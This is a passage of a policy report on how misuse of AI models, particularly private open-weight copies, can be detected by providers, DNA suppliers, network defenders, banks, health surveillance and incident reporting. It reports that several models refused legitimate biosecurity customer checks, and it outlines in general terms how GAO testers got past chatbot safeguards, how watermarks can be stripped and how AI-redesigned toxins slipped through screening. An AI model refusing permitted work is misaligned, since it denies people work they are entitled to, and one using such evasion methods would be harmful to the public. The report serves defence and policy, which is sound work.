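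### When attackers use several models

An attacker could use a hosted model for the hardest parts of a job and a private copy for the parts that a provider would refuse. The provider would then see only part of the activity, perhaps the most innocent-looking part. The espionage group had already divided its work into harmless-looking tasks while using Claude alone.

There is little public evidence of how often this happens. The security company Check Point found criminals using ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek together to improve spam campaigns, according to an older report by Candid.Technology. Anyone can download versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, but both are also available as online services, so the criminals may not have run a copy themselves. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report describes accounts that used ChatGPT alongside other tools. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*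 (2026) lists social media accounts among those tools, but their use doesn't show that a second model was involved.

AI companies are badly placed to tell whether an attacker who stops using their models partway through an attack has switched to a private copy of a model or given up. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so its records would end the same way in both cases.

When someone runs a copied model on another company's servers, that company may still have records of how it was used. In November 2025 Google's threat researchers described malware that Russian state hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware requested commands from an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosted service. Qwen's developer could not see those requests, but Hugging Face was in a position to log them and close the account.

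Criminals also still make extensive use of the big commercial services, according to Transmit Security, which sells fraud prevention. It says convenience often matters more to them than a model's performance. For now, the companies that run these services, which are best placed to detect misuse, still see a good deal of criminal activity. They are less likely to see the people who take the most care to hide, who may also be the most dangerous.

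### Whether providers noticed government testers

Covert tests can supply some of the information that threat reports lack, because the testers know exactly which accounts are misusing a model. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested the four chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the investigators triggered safeguards on all four services (refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts) but got past them every time.

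A provider can refuse a request without acting against the user who made it. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports from the full study that one company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the test had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the conversations the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible.

One clear suspension in four is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate, and the companies say they are still improving their safeguards. A company may also have flagged an account internally without the investigators knowing. But each test took less than 12 hours, whereas the espionage group exposed itself through sustained activity. Providers may therefore be better at catching people who need a model's help throughout a long operation than people who need only a few answers.

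### Tracing a model to its source

Police who find a model on a seized computer may want to know where it came from. A distribution site may want to know whether an upload is a modified version of a model it has already removed. Establishing a model's origin and history is called model provenance, and there are two main ways to do it.

One method is to hide a watermark in the model's weights. In a simplified version, the developer secretly picks 10,000 weights, raises half of them slightly and lowers the other half. In an unmarked model, the averages of the two groups would differ only by chance, typically by about 2% of the weights' standard deviation (a measure of their spread). Moving each chosen weight by 10% of the standard deviation would make the averages differ by about 20%, ten times the usual chance difference. Anyone with the list of chosen weights can check for the mark, but the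 altered weights would be hard to find without it among billions of others.

The other way is to infer a model's ancestry, which works even if nobody planned for it. Retraining usually changes most weights only a little, so a modified model stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Investigators can compare the two sets of weights. If the suspect model is available only through a hosted service, they have to compare the two models' answers to unusual prompts instead. Similar answers are weaker evidence, because unrelated models may share training text.

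Both methods can survive light retraining, but a determined person can defeat them by altering many weights at once, blending several models together, or rearranging a model's internal parts so that the weights no longer match the secret list. That person could also train a new model on the old one's answers, and the two models need not share any weights.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, people can get round these techniques with some effort, but the techniques could still be useful, just as police still find fingerprints even though burglars can wear gloves. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution sites to build the checks into their systems. A list of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, includes better tools for tracing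 harmful models.

Provenance identifies a model, not its user. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same watermark, so finding it on a criminal's computer reveals only which model the criminal chose. A watermark is more useful when a developer shares weights with a limited group. If Meta had put a different mark in each copy of Llama that it gave to researchers in 2023, it might have been able to work out whose copy leaked, although the weights would already have been online.

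### Checking who the customers are

Hosts and cloud firms could verify their customers' identities, as banks have to. The UK AI Security Institute lists this practice, known as "know your customer", among the ways to monitor how people use a model and to give some users more access than others. A verified name also makes a ban harder to evade and gives the police a starting point for an investigation.

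A check might have done more in the espionage case, where the operators claimed to work for security firms. Anthropic could have asked them to prove it before letting them use Claude for security work. A state-backed group could probably create a front company, but this takes time and leaves more records.

Identity checks do much less against stolen accounts. The customer whose API key the criminals took could have passed any check, and the criminals would have benefited from that customer's good standing. Checks also work poorly if only some companies do them, particularly for open-weight models, because an offender can look for a host that doesn't check. Even if a rule covered every host in one country, offenders could still use hosts abroad.

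Identity checks also have drawbacks for legitimate customers. A host that stores passports alongside prompts can connect a person's name to their medical worries, legal problems or political views. Thieves would want that database, and some governments might too. A journalist or dissident may have good reason to stay anonymous, and some people have no suitable documents. A host can reduce these problems by asking for proof of identity only when a customer wants access to a risky capability or a large amount of computing power, but it then learns less about its other customers.

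False alarms are a problem for any system that looks for rare behaviour. A host with a million accounts might have 100 that are involved in serious misuse. If its monitoring flagged 95% of those accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, it would catch 95 real cases but also raise about 5,000 false alarms, so more than 98% of its alarms would be wrong. Automatically suspending every flagged account would cut off about 5,000 innocent customers.

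A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the host reviews the flagged accounts' identity and history, and this clears 98% of the innocent customers while keeping 80% of the offenders. That leaves 76 offenders and about 100 innocent customers, few enough for people to investigate, but the two checks together miss 24 of the original 100 offenders. These figures also assume that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. For example, both may flag a security researcher who attacks systems with their owners' permission.

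The US government has approached customer identity through trade and national security powers, which depend largely on nationality. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch off both models for customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nationality is also a poor guide to misuse, since most foreign customers are harmless and some American customers are harmful.

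In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would apply to a foreigner who rents processors to run copied weights, but the reporting duty probably wouldn't, because someone with a finished model doesn't need to train one.

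## What DNA suppliers, network defenders and payment firms can detect

Someone with a private copy of a model can plan an attack without any AI company noticing, but carrying it out usually requires other people's services. A person who wants a particular gene has to order it or get a machine that makes it, an intruder has to connect to the victim's computers, and a fraudster has to move the money. The companies involved can see these actions even though they can't read the person's prompts.

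*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A model can supply some of the skill and knowledge, but the attacker has to find the organisation, infrastructure and money elsewhere, which tends to leave records.

These signals come later than a prompt would, so they leave less time to respond. They also rarely show whether anyone used AI. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that tracing an attack to a particular open-weight model is difficult because its user can switch off watermarks and keep no logs. Not knowing whether AI was involved matters little to a DNA supplier or a bank, but more to anyone trying to measure how much harm AI causes.

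### Checking a DNA order

Companies that make DNA to order receive a sequence over the internet and mail the DNA within days. Their checks on orders are especially important for biological design tools, AI models that work on DNA or protein sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these tools can't detect a user's intent and so can't refuse a request. If a tool's weights are public, the DNA supplier may be the first company able to examine the design.

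The think tank IFP notes that a DNA order shows the supplier what the customer wants and who the customer is. Suppliers that screen usually check the customer first. They compare a new customer's name against watchlists, confirm that the email address belongs to the customer's institution, and ask what the research is for.

When a DNA order arrives, software compares it with a database of sequences of concern, which come from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Government lists of dangerous agents don't specify sequences, so the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has had to compile its own database, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains.

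Vaccine researchers often need DNA from the pathogen they study, so a match doesn't mean the customer is dangerous. Staff therefore look for the customer's publications, patents and institutional records, and may ask for proof of a grant or a biosafety approval. A person then decides whether to send the order, reject it or ask for more information. The supplier can also report a suspicious customer to the police.

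DNA screening software works well on known sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent test sequences to developers without telling them which were hazardous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. Many of the disagreements were about which sequences should count as a concern.

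When a DNA order is flagged, screening the sequence costs £0.53 and checking the customer costs £73, according to estimates cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026). A supplier that skips the customer check saves money and fills honest customers' orders sooner.

AI could make the check cheaper. Acelas and colleagues paired each of 41 life scientists' profiles with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Five AI models and two human experts had to confirm where each customer worked, check sanctions lists and look for relevant research. The best model made the right choice 90.2% of the time and the experts 89.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using AI cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, including a person's time to make the final decision. The profiles came from real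 researchers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model or the experts would recognise an impostor.

The experiment also showed that refusals meant to prevent misuse can hinder detection. Acelas and colleagues had to exclude several OpenAI and Anthropic models because the models often refused to do the checks, citing biosecurity concerns.

### The 2025 test with AI-redesigned proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Some AI models can propose a different chain that should fold into a similar shape. If such a protein works but its sequence looks unfamiliar, software that searches for known sequences may miss it.

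A team led by Microsoft tested this and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes the method. The team used three open-source models to design 76,080 variants of 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins. They used another AI tool to predict each variant's shape and estimate which were more likely to work. Four developers of screening software then tested their tools on the sequences.

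The tools flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the variants. Performance differed widely between tools, with one flagging only about 23% of the variants while others were already more reliable (Ticong, 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*).

The team told suppliers and government experts about the weakness and helped repair the software before publishing. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report that the repaired tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that were more likely to work. Ticong gives a lower average of 72%, which seems to include variants that would probably not work. Neither average is directly comparable with the earlier 23%, which was for a single tool.

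The 3% miss rate doesn't show how many attacks would succeed. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful, as Science News notes in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The study also tested only the software, and an attacker would still have to get past the customer check, then produce and use the protein. But better software doesn't help at suppliers that don't screen orders.

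Later work is mostly reassuring. In a laboratory study with harmless proteins, researchers found signs that existing design tools may not be good enough to make a working protein that the repaired software would miss. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the software could recognise redesigned genes from short pieces. Two of the four tools did this well unchanged, and the other two improved after an upgrade. However, the researchers mainly chose sequences that at least three of the tools had already detected at full length, so the results provide little evidence about the variants that the tools had missed.

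The same researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI-designed sequences resemble natural ones less. Suppliers would then need software that predicts what a sequence does, and none is ready for everyday use. In September 2025, researchers published the first working virus genomes written entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. According to *ADAPT*, these genomes still resembled the natural virus closely enough for existing screening to detect them.

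All these detection rates come from tests, because there are hardly any real attempts to measure. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, who helped write the 2025 study, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. So even a supplier with a perfect record has learned very little about how it would do against a capable attacker.

### Who screens, and who has to

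Few good figures exist for the share of suppliers that screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, has long said that they account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That is a share of capacity rather than of companies, and the many small companies outside the group could still supply an attacker. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 target of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers, which implies that fewer do so today.

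The consortium introduced its voluntary standards in 2009. According to Acelas and colleagues, as of July 2026 no country explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers. The United States moved closer to such a requirement with a national policy on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both customers and orders. The government is phasing in the policy over 340 days (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

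The policy reaches suppliers only through federally funded customers, so a company with none can ignore it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes it will push companies to screen all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford points out that NIST must do much of the work quickly without a clear budget, but he still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

A Senate bill from January 2026, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would cover the remaining customers by having the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis companies to screen all orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). After the November policy came out, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged Congress to close the gap, since legislation has already been drafted.

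Britain and New Zealand have also put forward screening frameworks, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. The EU's Biotech Act, still a draft in July 2026, may make customer checks compulsory. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening even without a treaty, because they want to keep their access to the American market. That incentive is weaker for companies that sell mainly in their own countries.

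Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory, are harder to supervise because no supplier has to see the sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends building screening into the machines in a way that users can't easily alter. The American policy applies to new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older ones already in laboratories, but doesn't require them to.

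Each supplier also sees only its own orders. Sharing records would help suppliers notice suspicious activity across several companies, but customers may not want competitors to learn what they are working on. A system such as SecureDNA may partly address this concern, because it can check a sequence against a database of hazards without revealing either one.

### Intruders on a network

A DNA supplier can stop an order before the customer has anything dangerous, but network defenders usually get their clearest signals after an intruder is inside the network.

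Network sensors record which machines connect to each other, when, and how much data they exchange. Endpoint monitoring software runs on individual laptops and servers and records which programs start, what started them and which files they change. Login records show the account, device and approximate location.

Older security software looks mainly for signatures, which are distinctive pieces of known malicious programs. AI makes signatures less useful, because a model can write a slightly different program for every victim. Behaviour-based detection looks for suspicious actions instead. Suppose an intruder uses a phishing email to steal a salesperson's password. At two in the morning, the account requests a list of all administrators, tries to log in to 60 servers and starts sending large files to an unfamiliar address. An administrator might have a good reason to do any of these things,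 but together, from a sales account, they should set off an alarm.

The alarm doesn't depend on whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI model issued the commands, because any intruder has to find the files, get permission to open them and send them out. The company can also create decoy accounts that employees have no reason to use. A login to one is suspicious whatever tool the intruder uses, and false alarms are rare.

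Better tools can still help an intruder hide. A patient intruder can use a stolen account only during office hours and open only the files its owner normally opens. De Gregorio also warns that attackers can design programs to fool AI-based detectors, and that false alarms can overwhelm the people who investigate them. An intruder who works quickly is easier to notice but leaves defenders less time to respond. In the 2025 espionage case, the group carried out several operations per second, which could have stood out in a victim's records, though ordinary scanning programs can be just as fast.

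Security firms call the time from intrusion to detection dwell time. In *M-Trends 2025*, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported a median dwell time of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when organisations found the intruder themselves and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police, told them. It was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand, so a short dwell time can mean that the attackers have finished the attack.

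Finding an intruder after 11 days is far too late to stop a fast theft. In one example from the espionage case, Claude copied and sorted a database in two to six hours. A company that found the intruder after 11 days could still prevent further thefts, but the intruder would already have the database.

The comparison is rough. Mandiant's figure covers only cases the company worked on and leaves out intrusions that nobody has found. It also predates the espionage campaign, so it can't show whether AI has made attackers harder or easier to catch. Even so, defenders who want to stop a theft as fast as that one need to act within hours. Software can disconnect a suspicious machine immediately, but in a hospital it could mistakenly cut off equipment that doctors are using.

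### Payments and phone calls

A fraudster can use a private model to write convincing messages or imitate a relative's voice, but the money usually has to pass through a bank. The sender's bank looks for payments that don't fit the customer's habits, such as a large transfer to a new recipient from an unfamiliar device. The recipient's bank can look for accounts that receive money from several strangers and pass it on within minutes. Either bank may be able to hold a suspicious payment while someone investigates.

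Phone companies can notice one line making thousands of very short calls, or a burst of identical text messages. They can also tell a bank that a customer's number has just moved to a new SIM card, which sometimes means a thief has taken it over to receive security codes. An AI-generated voice doesn't change any of these patterns. But a scammer who makes a few well-researched calls won't produce as much traffic, and one who uses a messaging app may avoid the phone company's checks altogether.

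The trade association UK Finance reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2025* that British banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, while £722 million got through. Banks therefore stopped about 67p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. AI companies have no similar rate for misuse of their models. Banks learn about many of the frauds they miss because customers notice missing money.

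The 67p covers only payments that the customer didn't approve, such as purchases with a stolen card. Customers lost about £450 million more in 2024 to scams that tricked them into sending the money themselves. AI is likely to be especially useful for these scams, because they depend on persuasion. They are also harder for a bank to detect, since the real customer logs in from the usual device and confirms the payment. The bank may have to rely on what it knows about the recipient, or on persuading the customer that the scammer's story is false.

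Payment records are much less useful for detecting someone preparing a weapon, because the purchases may be small and look like ordinary laboratory supplies. The table compares what the main services can detect and when.

| Service | Signal | When it appears | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA supplier | Sequence ordered; customer's identity and research record | Before the customer has the DNA | Some suppliers don't screen |
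| Maker of benchtop synthesisers | Buyer's identity; sequences, if the machine checks them | At purchase, or just before the machine makes the DNA | Older machines already in use |
| Network monitoring | Unusual connections and large transfers | Usually after entry, sometimes before the theft is complete | Theft can take only hours |
| Endpoint monitoring | Unusual programs, logins and file changes | From the intruder's first actions on a machine | Stolen accounts used in normal ways |
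| Bank | Unusual payments; accounts that quickly pass money on | As the money moves | Customers tricked into approving payments |
| Phone company | Mass calls or texts; recent SIM changes | While the fraudster is contacting victims or taking over an account | Small numbers of targeted calls; messaging apps |

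## What public authorities can detect

A DNA supplier, a bank and a hospital may each hold evidence of part of an attack, but they normally have no right to see the others' records. A government can order people to report certain events, get a court's permission to search computers and accounts, and use informants and intercepted messages. It can then compare what it learns about many victims.

Suppose three hospitals in different towns each admit a patient with severe pneumonia whose tests all come back negative. Each doctor may reasonably treat the case as a one-off. A health agency that receives all three reports can find out that the patients attended the same conference. Similarly, a cyber agency that receives reports of several break-ins can recognise them as one campaign.

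Most of this information arrives after someone has fallen ill or lost data, so it gives authorities less time to respond than a suspicious DNA order does. Informants and intercepted messages can reveal a plan earlier, but agencies rarely publish what they learn from them.

### Noticing an outbreak

The oldest method is clinical reporting, in which doctors and laboratories tell the health authorities about patients with certain diseases. In England a doctor has three days to do this, or 24 hours if the case is urgent. A report identifies a patient, so health workers can start tracing contacts straight away. But the patient first has to feel ill, see a doctor and get the right test, and no test exists for a disease that nobody has seen before. Doctors may still notice unusual symptoms, though that can take a long time if people are infectious well before they feel ill. American doctors first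 reported what became known as AIDS in 1981, in five men in Los Angeles. HIV had been spreading for years by then.

Infected people also shed traces of many viruses into sewage, whether or not they see a doctor. The usual sewage test, PCR, uses short pieces of DNA that attach only to the genes of a chosen virus, then copies whatever they attach to. It is fast, fairly cheap and good at finding small traces. *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System*, a study of 281 US counties, found that sewage tests showed COVID-19 outbreaks four to six days before reported cases did.

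A PCR test detects only the genetic sequences it was designed to target. In February 2026, two people in Wisconsin had measles linked to travel. A widely used sewage test detected one person's virus before the case was reported but missed the other's, which belonged to a different genetic type, according to *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*. The developers then released an improved test. Someone designing a pathogen could change the targeted genes on purpose, and health officials would have no earlier case to warn them that the test would miss it.

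Metagenomic sequencing lets a laboratory look for pathogens without choosing one in advance. The laboratory breaks up all the genetic material in a sample, reads billions of short fragments and compares them with databases of known organisms. *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing* (Poretsky et al.) describes how this method found measles in the sewage of Cook County, Illinois. The virus apparently came from one child in an area of more than a million people.

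The detection was impressively sensitive, but the result came too late to help. The laboratory analysed the sample of 14 September 2025 on 3 October, 19 days later. The county had already confirmed the child's infection through an ordinary diagnosis in September, according to CIDRAP.

A new virus is also harder to recognise than measles. One clue that a virus was engineered is a fragment that begins like a known virus and continues with genes that don't belong there. If the whole sequence is unfamiliar, software has less to compare it with. IFP suggests that AI could help by predicting the shape of the protein that a strange fragment encodes. If the predicted shape resembled that of the protein influenza uses to enter human cells, a person would investigate.

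### What sequencing costs

Nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, so a laboratory has to read an enormous number of fragments to find a rare virus. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American early-warning project now called SecureBio Detection, has estimated how many fragments are needed.

*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) compared the amount of each virus in 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies with the number of people who had it at the time. When 1% of people caught COVID-19 in a week, about one sequenced fragment in 4 million came from the virus in the most sensitive study, and about one in 2.6 billion in the least sensitive.

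The researchers counted a virus as detected once a laboratory had read 100 of its fragments. In the most sensitive study, a laboratory would have to read about 430 million fragments a week to reach 100 by the time 1% of people had been infected. The table gives the yearly cost of weekly sequencing at one site. Each range runs from the cheapest study to the most expensive.

| Virus and method | Detected by 1% infected | Detected by 0.01% infected |
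|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, all material sequenced | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| COVID-19 virus, all material sequenced | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| COVID-19 virus, known viruses picked out first | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through faeces. The ranges are probably wide because sewers and laboratory methods differ, so a city can't assume it will pay the lower price. In the last row, the laboratory used probes to pull out about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing. This costs much less, but it has much of PCR's weakness, since a new virus might not match any of the probes.

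The 100-fragment rule is also an assumption. It equates detecting a virus with counting its fragments, which is reasonable if the virus is already in the database but optimistic if analysts still have to recognise it. The four studies contained too little influenza for a reliable estimate.

Kaufman (2025), in *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System*, estimated that the observatory could typically flag a new virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. In a city of a million, that is up to about 20,000 people. The estimate assumed three of the largest available sequencing runs each week, funded by a one-year grant of $3 million, and nine days from sample to result. It was based on only about 300 observations of influenza.

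The delay matters because an outbreak keeps growing while the laboratory works. If infections double every three days, the 2% for a nine-day delay rises to about 6% for fourteen days and falls to 0.5% for three, with the same amount of sequencing. In 2026 SecureBio still needed fourteen days. It has a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut this to three within a year, mostly through faster transport, automation and computing.

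Kaufman agrees that even 1% is too late to stop an outbreak at the start. The system is meant for a virus that spreads silently and might otherwise go undetected until most people have been infected. If a disease quickly put people in hospital, doctors would probably notice it first.

Testing travellers could give an earlier warning of a virus from abroad. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes sequencing nasal swabs from passengers at 20 American airports, for $44 million a year. In simulations, this detected a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers. Testing sewage from aircraft at six airports would cost $10 million and detect the virus before it had infected 0.04%. These percentages are shares of travellers, so they aren't comparable with the 2% figure for city residents. A virus released inside the United States could spread for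 some time before it appeared among arriving passengers.

### What runs in the US and Britain

Most American sewage programmes use PCR to look for familiar diseases. From financial year 2020 to 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genetic monitoring of diseases. According to *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), that paid for some monitoring at about 1,500 sites, covering 45% of the population. Funding fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027.

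Untargeted sequencing is done on a much smaller scale. The network that found measles in Cook County takes weekly samples at 30 sites in 10 states. CBS News reports that the CDC tests aircraft sewage at only four airports. A programme in Houston can sequence everything in a sewage sample for as little as $500, and Adalja and colleagues calculate that testing 1,000 sites twice a week at that price would cost about $52 million a year. They don't estimate how many people would be infected before such a system detected an outbreak. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* finds that, more generally, officials lack evidence on what different designs would cost and how well they would work.

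The government doesn't always combine the information it has. Some airport programmes don't routinely send their results to the nearest city, and some sewage programmes have no link to the local health officials who would have to act. Sharing more also has risks, because untargeted sequencing can pick up human DNA and results from a small area could stigmatise the people who live there.

The UK Health Security Agency's (UKHSA) PRISM programme monitors sewage from about 25 million people in England. According to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026), the programme currently checks whether common viruses such as influenza and norovirus are present, but does not measure how their levels change. It is also trying untargeted sequencing on the same samples. A £3 million investment will add sites and new targets, including measles and Lassa fever, but the agency still has to compare the results with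 other methods before using them more widely.

Britain is also sequencing samples from patients. In January 2025 UKHSA launched a pilot called mSCAPE, which pools anonymous pathogen data from hospital laboratories that use metagenomic sequencing for diagnosis. The pilot covers only people ill enough to be tested, but a doctor can connect an unusual result to a patient's symptoms, which isn't possible with sewage samples.

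### Reports of cyberattacks

Companies often prefer to keep a break-in quiet, so many governments make reporting compulsory. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information require companies to report stolen personal data. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires reports of attacks on important services. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about serious incidents, and a 2022 law called CIRCIA sets reporting deadlines for critical infrastructure but leaves the details to regulations.

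| Rule | Who reports | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, and its British version | Organisations whose data breach puts people at risk | 72 hours |
| Japanese privacy law | Businesses with a serious data breach, including one caused by a suspected attack | About 3 to 5 days, then a fuller report |
| NIS2 | Energy, transport, health and other important services | Early warning in 24 hours, more detail in 72 |
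| SEC rules | Companies listed in the United States | Four business days after judging the incident material |
| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom |

The time allowed for reporting an incident usually starts when the organisation becomes aware of it. If an intruder goes unnoticed for a month, the report can therefore meet the deadline even though it arrives at least a month after the intrusion began. Most victims of ordinary fraud have no duty to report it, and some are too embarrassed to do so.

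Authorities can still use the reports to detect a change that no single victim could see. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com (November 2026) in *Double Trouble*. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

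On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, Newsweek, 2026). Organisations that had not yet noticed an intruder could use the warning to check their networks. The public warning came about two months after the earliest activity it described, though the FBI may have told some victims privately before then.

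### How much of a rise is due to AI

The eightfold rise in Japan's figures is too large to be chance, so it is good evidence that something changed, though much weaker evidence of the cause. If criminals break into one payroll company that serves 300 businesses, the regulator may receive 300 reports of a single attack. A newly discovered flaw in popular software can lead to many break-ins using ordinary tools. News of attacks may also lead companies to search their networks and find intruders who entered months earlier.

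The reporting laws also don't specifically require victims to say whether the attacker used AI, and victims often can't tell. Investigators may infer it from the speed of an attack or the style of its code, but neither proves it. They have firmer evidence when they seize the attacker's computer or when the provider of a hosted model finds the matching account. A private copy of a model leaves no such account, so investigators will tend to miss attackers who used one.

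Proving that an attacker used AI doesn't establish how much harm AI caused. Suppose investigators confirmed that AI played a part in 500 of the 830 breaches, and that the attackers would have succeeded in 400 of those anyway. AI would then have caused 100 breaches, about an eighth of the total. If the attackers would have succeeded in only 50 without AI, it would have caused 450. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones. A regulator could narrow the range by closely investigating a random sample of reports every few months, which would at least show whether the share involving AI was rising.

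A government deciding whether to restrict open-weight models needs to know how many attacks depended on them, and a count of breaches can't provide that.

### AI incident reports

Some newer laws require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting limit for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

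The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives developers that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach and ten days for a death.

The European code counts the theft of model weights as a reportable breach, so officials could learn within days that an uncontrolled copy exists. In California, a theft on its own counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and by then the warning is much less useful.

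All these duties fall on developers, who often don't know how copies of their models are used. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and uses it to steal records from a hospital, the developer may never hear about it. The hospital will report the theft to the privacy regulator, probably without knowing that a model was involved. A company that only hosts someone else's model generally doesn't count as its developer, so it may have no duty to report the attack even if it notices it.

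In California, anyone may report a critical safety incident, including a victim or a researcher who recognises the model involved. That could help in a few cases, but the person would need evidence that is usually on the attacker's machine. Authorities will therefore learn little about how people use copied models from a low number of reports under these laws.

### Learning of misuse without the logs

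Researchers and police have other ways to detect AI misuse. Juelich's study of Boko Haram is the most detailed public example for a terrorist group. It draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade and needed that time to build trust, as MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) notes.

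In interviews, former commanders described dedicated AI teams of five to 20 people who asked models for help with daily operations. Over several years, Islamic State had supplied one faction with encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on getting past safeguards, ASIS International reports. The members used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, so some of the companies may have had records of the conversations. But a company would have seen separate accounts, while the interviews revealed the organisation behind them, including who trained whom and how the answers reached fighters.

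Interviews would work just as well if the group had run a private copy. But people may misremember, exaggerate or keep quiet about their own crimes, and those who agree to talk may differ from those who don't. This evidence also arrives late. The group had started using AI years before Juelich did the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, and the study came out in July 2026. The study can help governments prepare for the next group, but it came too late to interrupt much of the activity it described.

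Watching extremists' online channels is faster. DW reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot found supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing groups sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Such conversations show interest and give some idea of methods, but they don't show who will attempt an attack. People who are careful enough to run a model privately may also avoid discussing it on Telegram.

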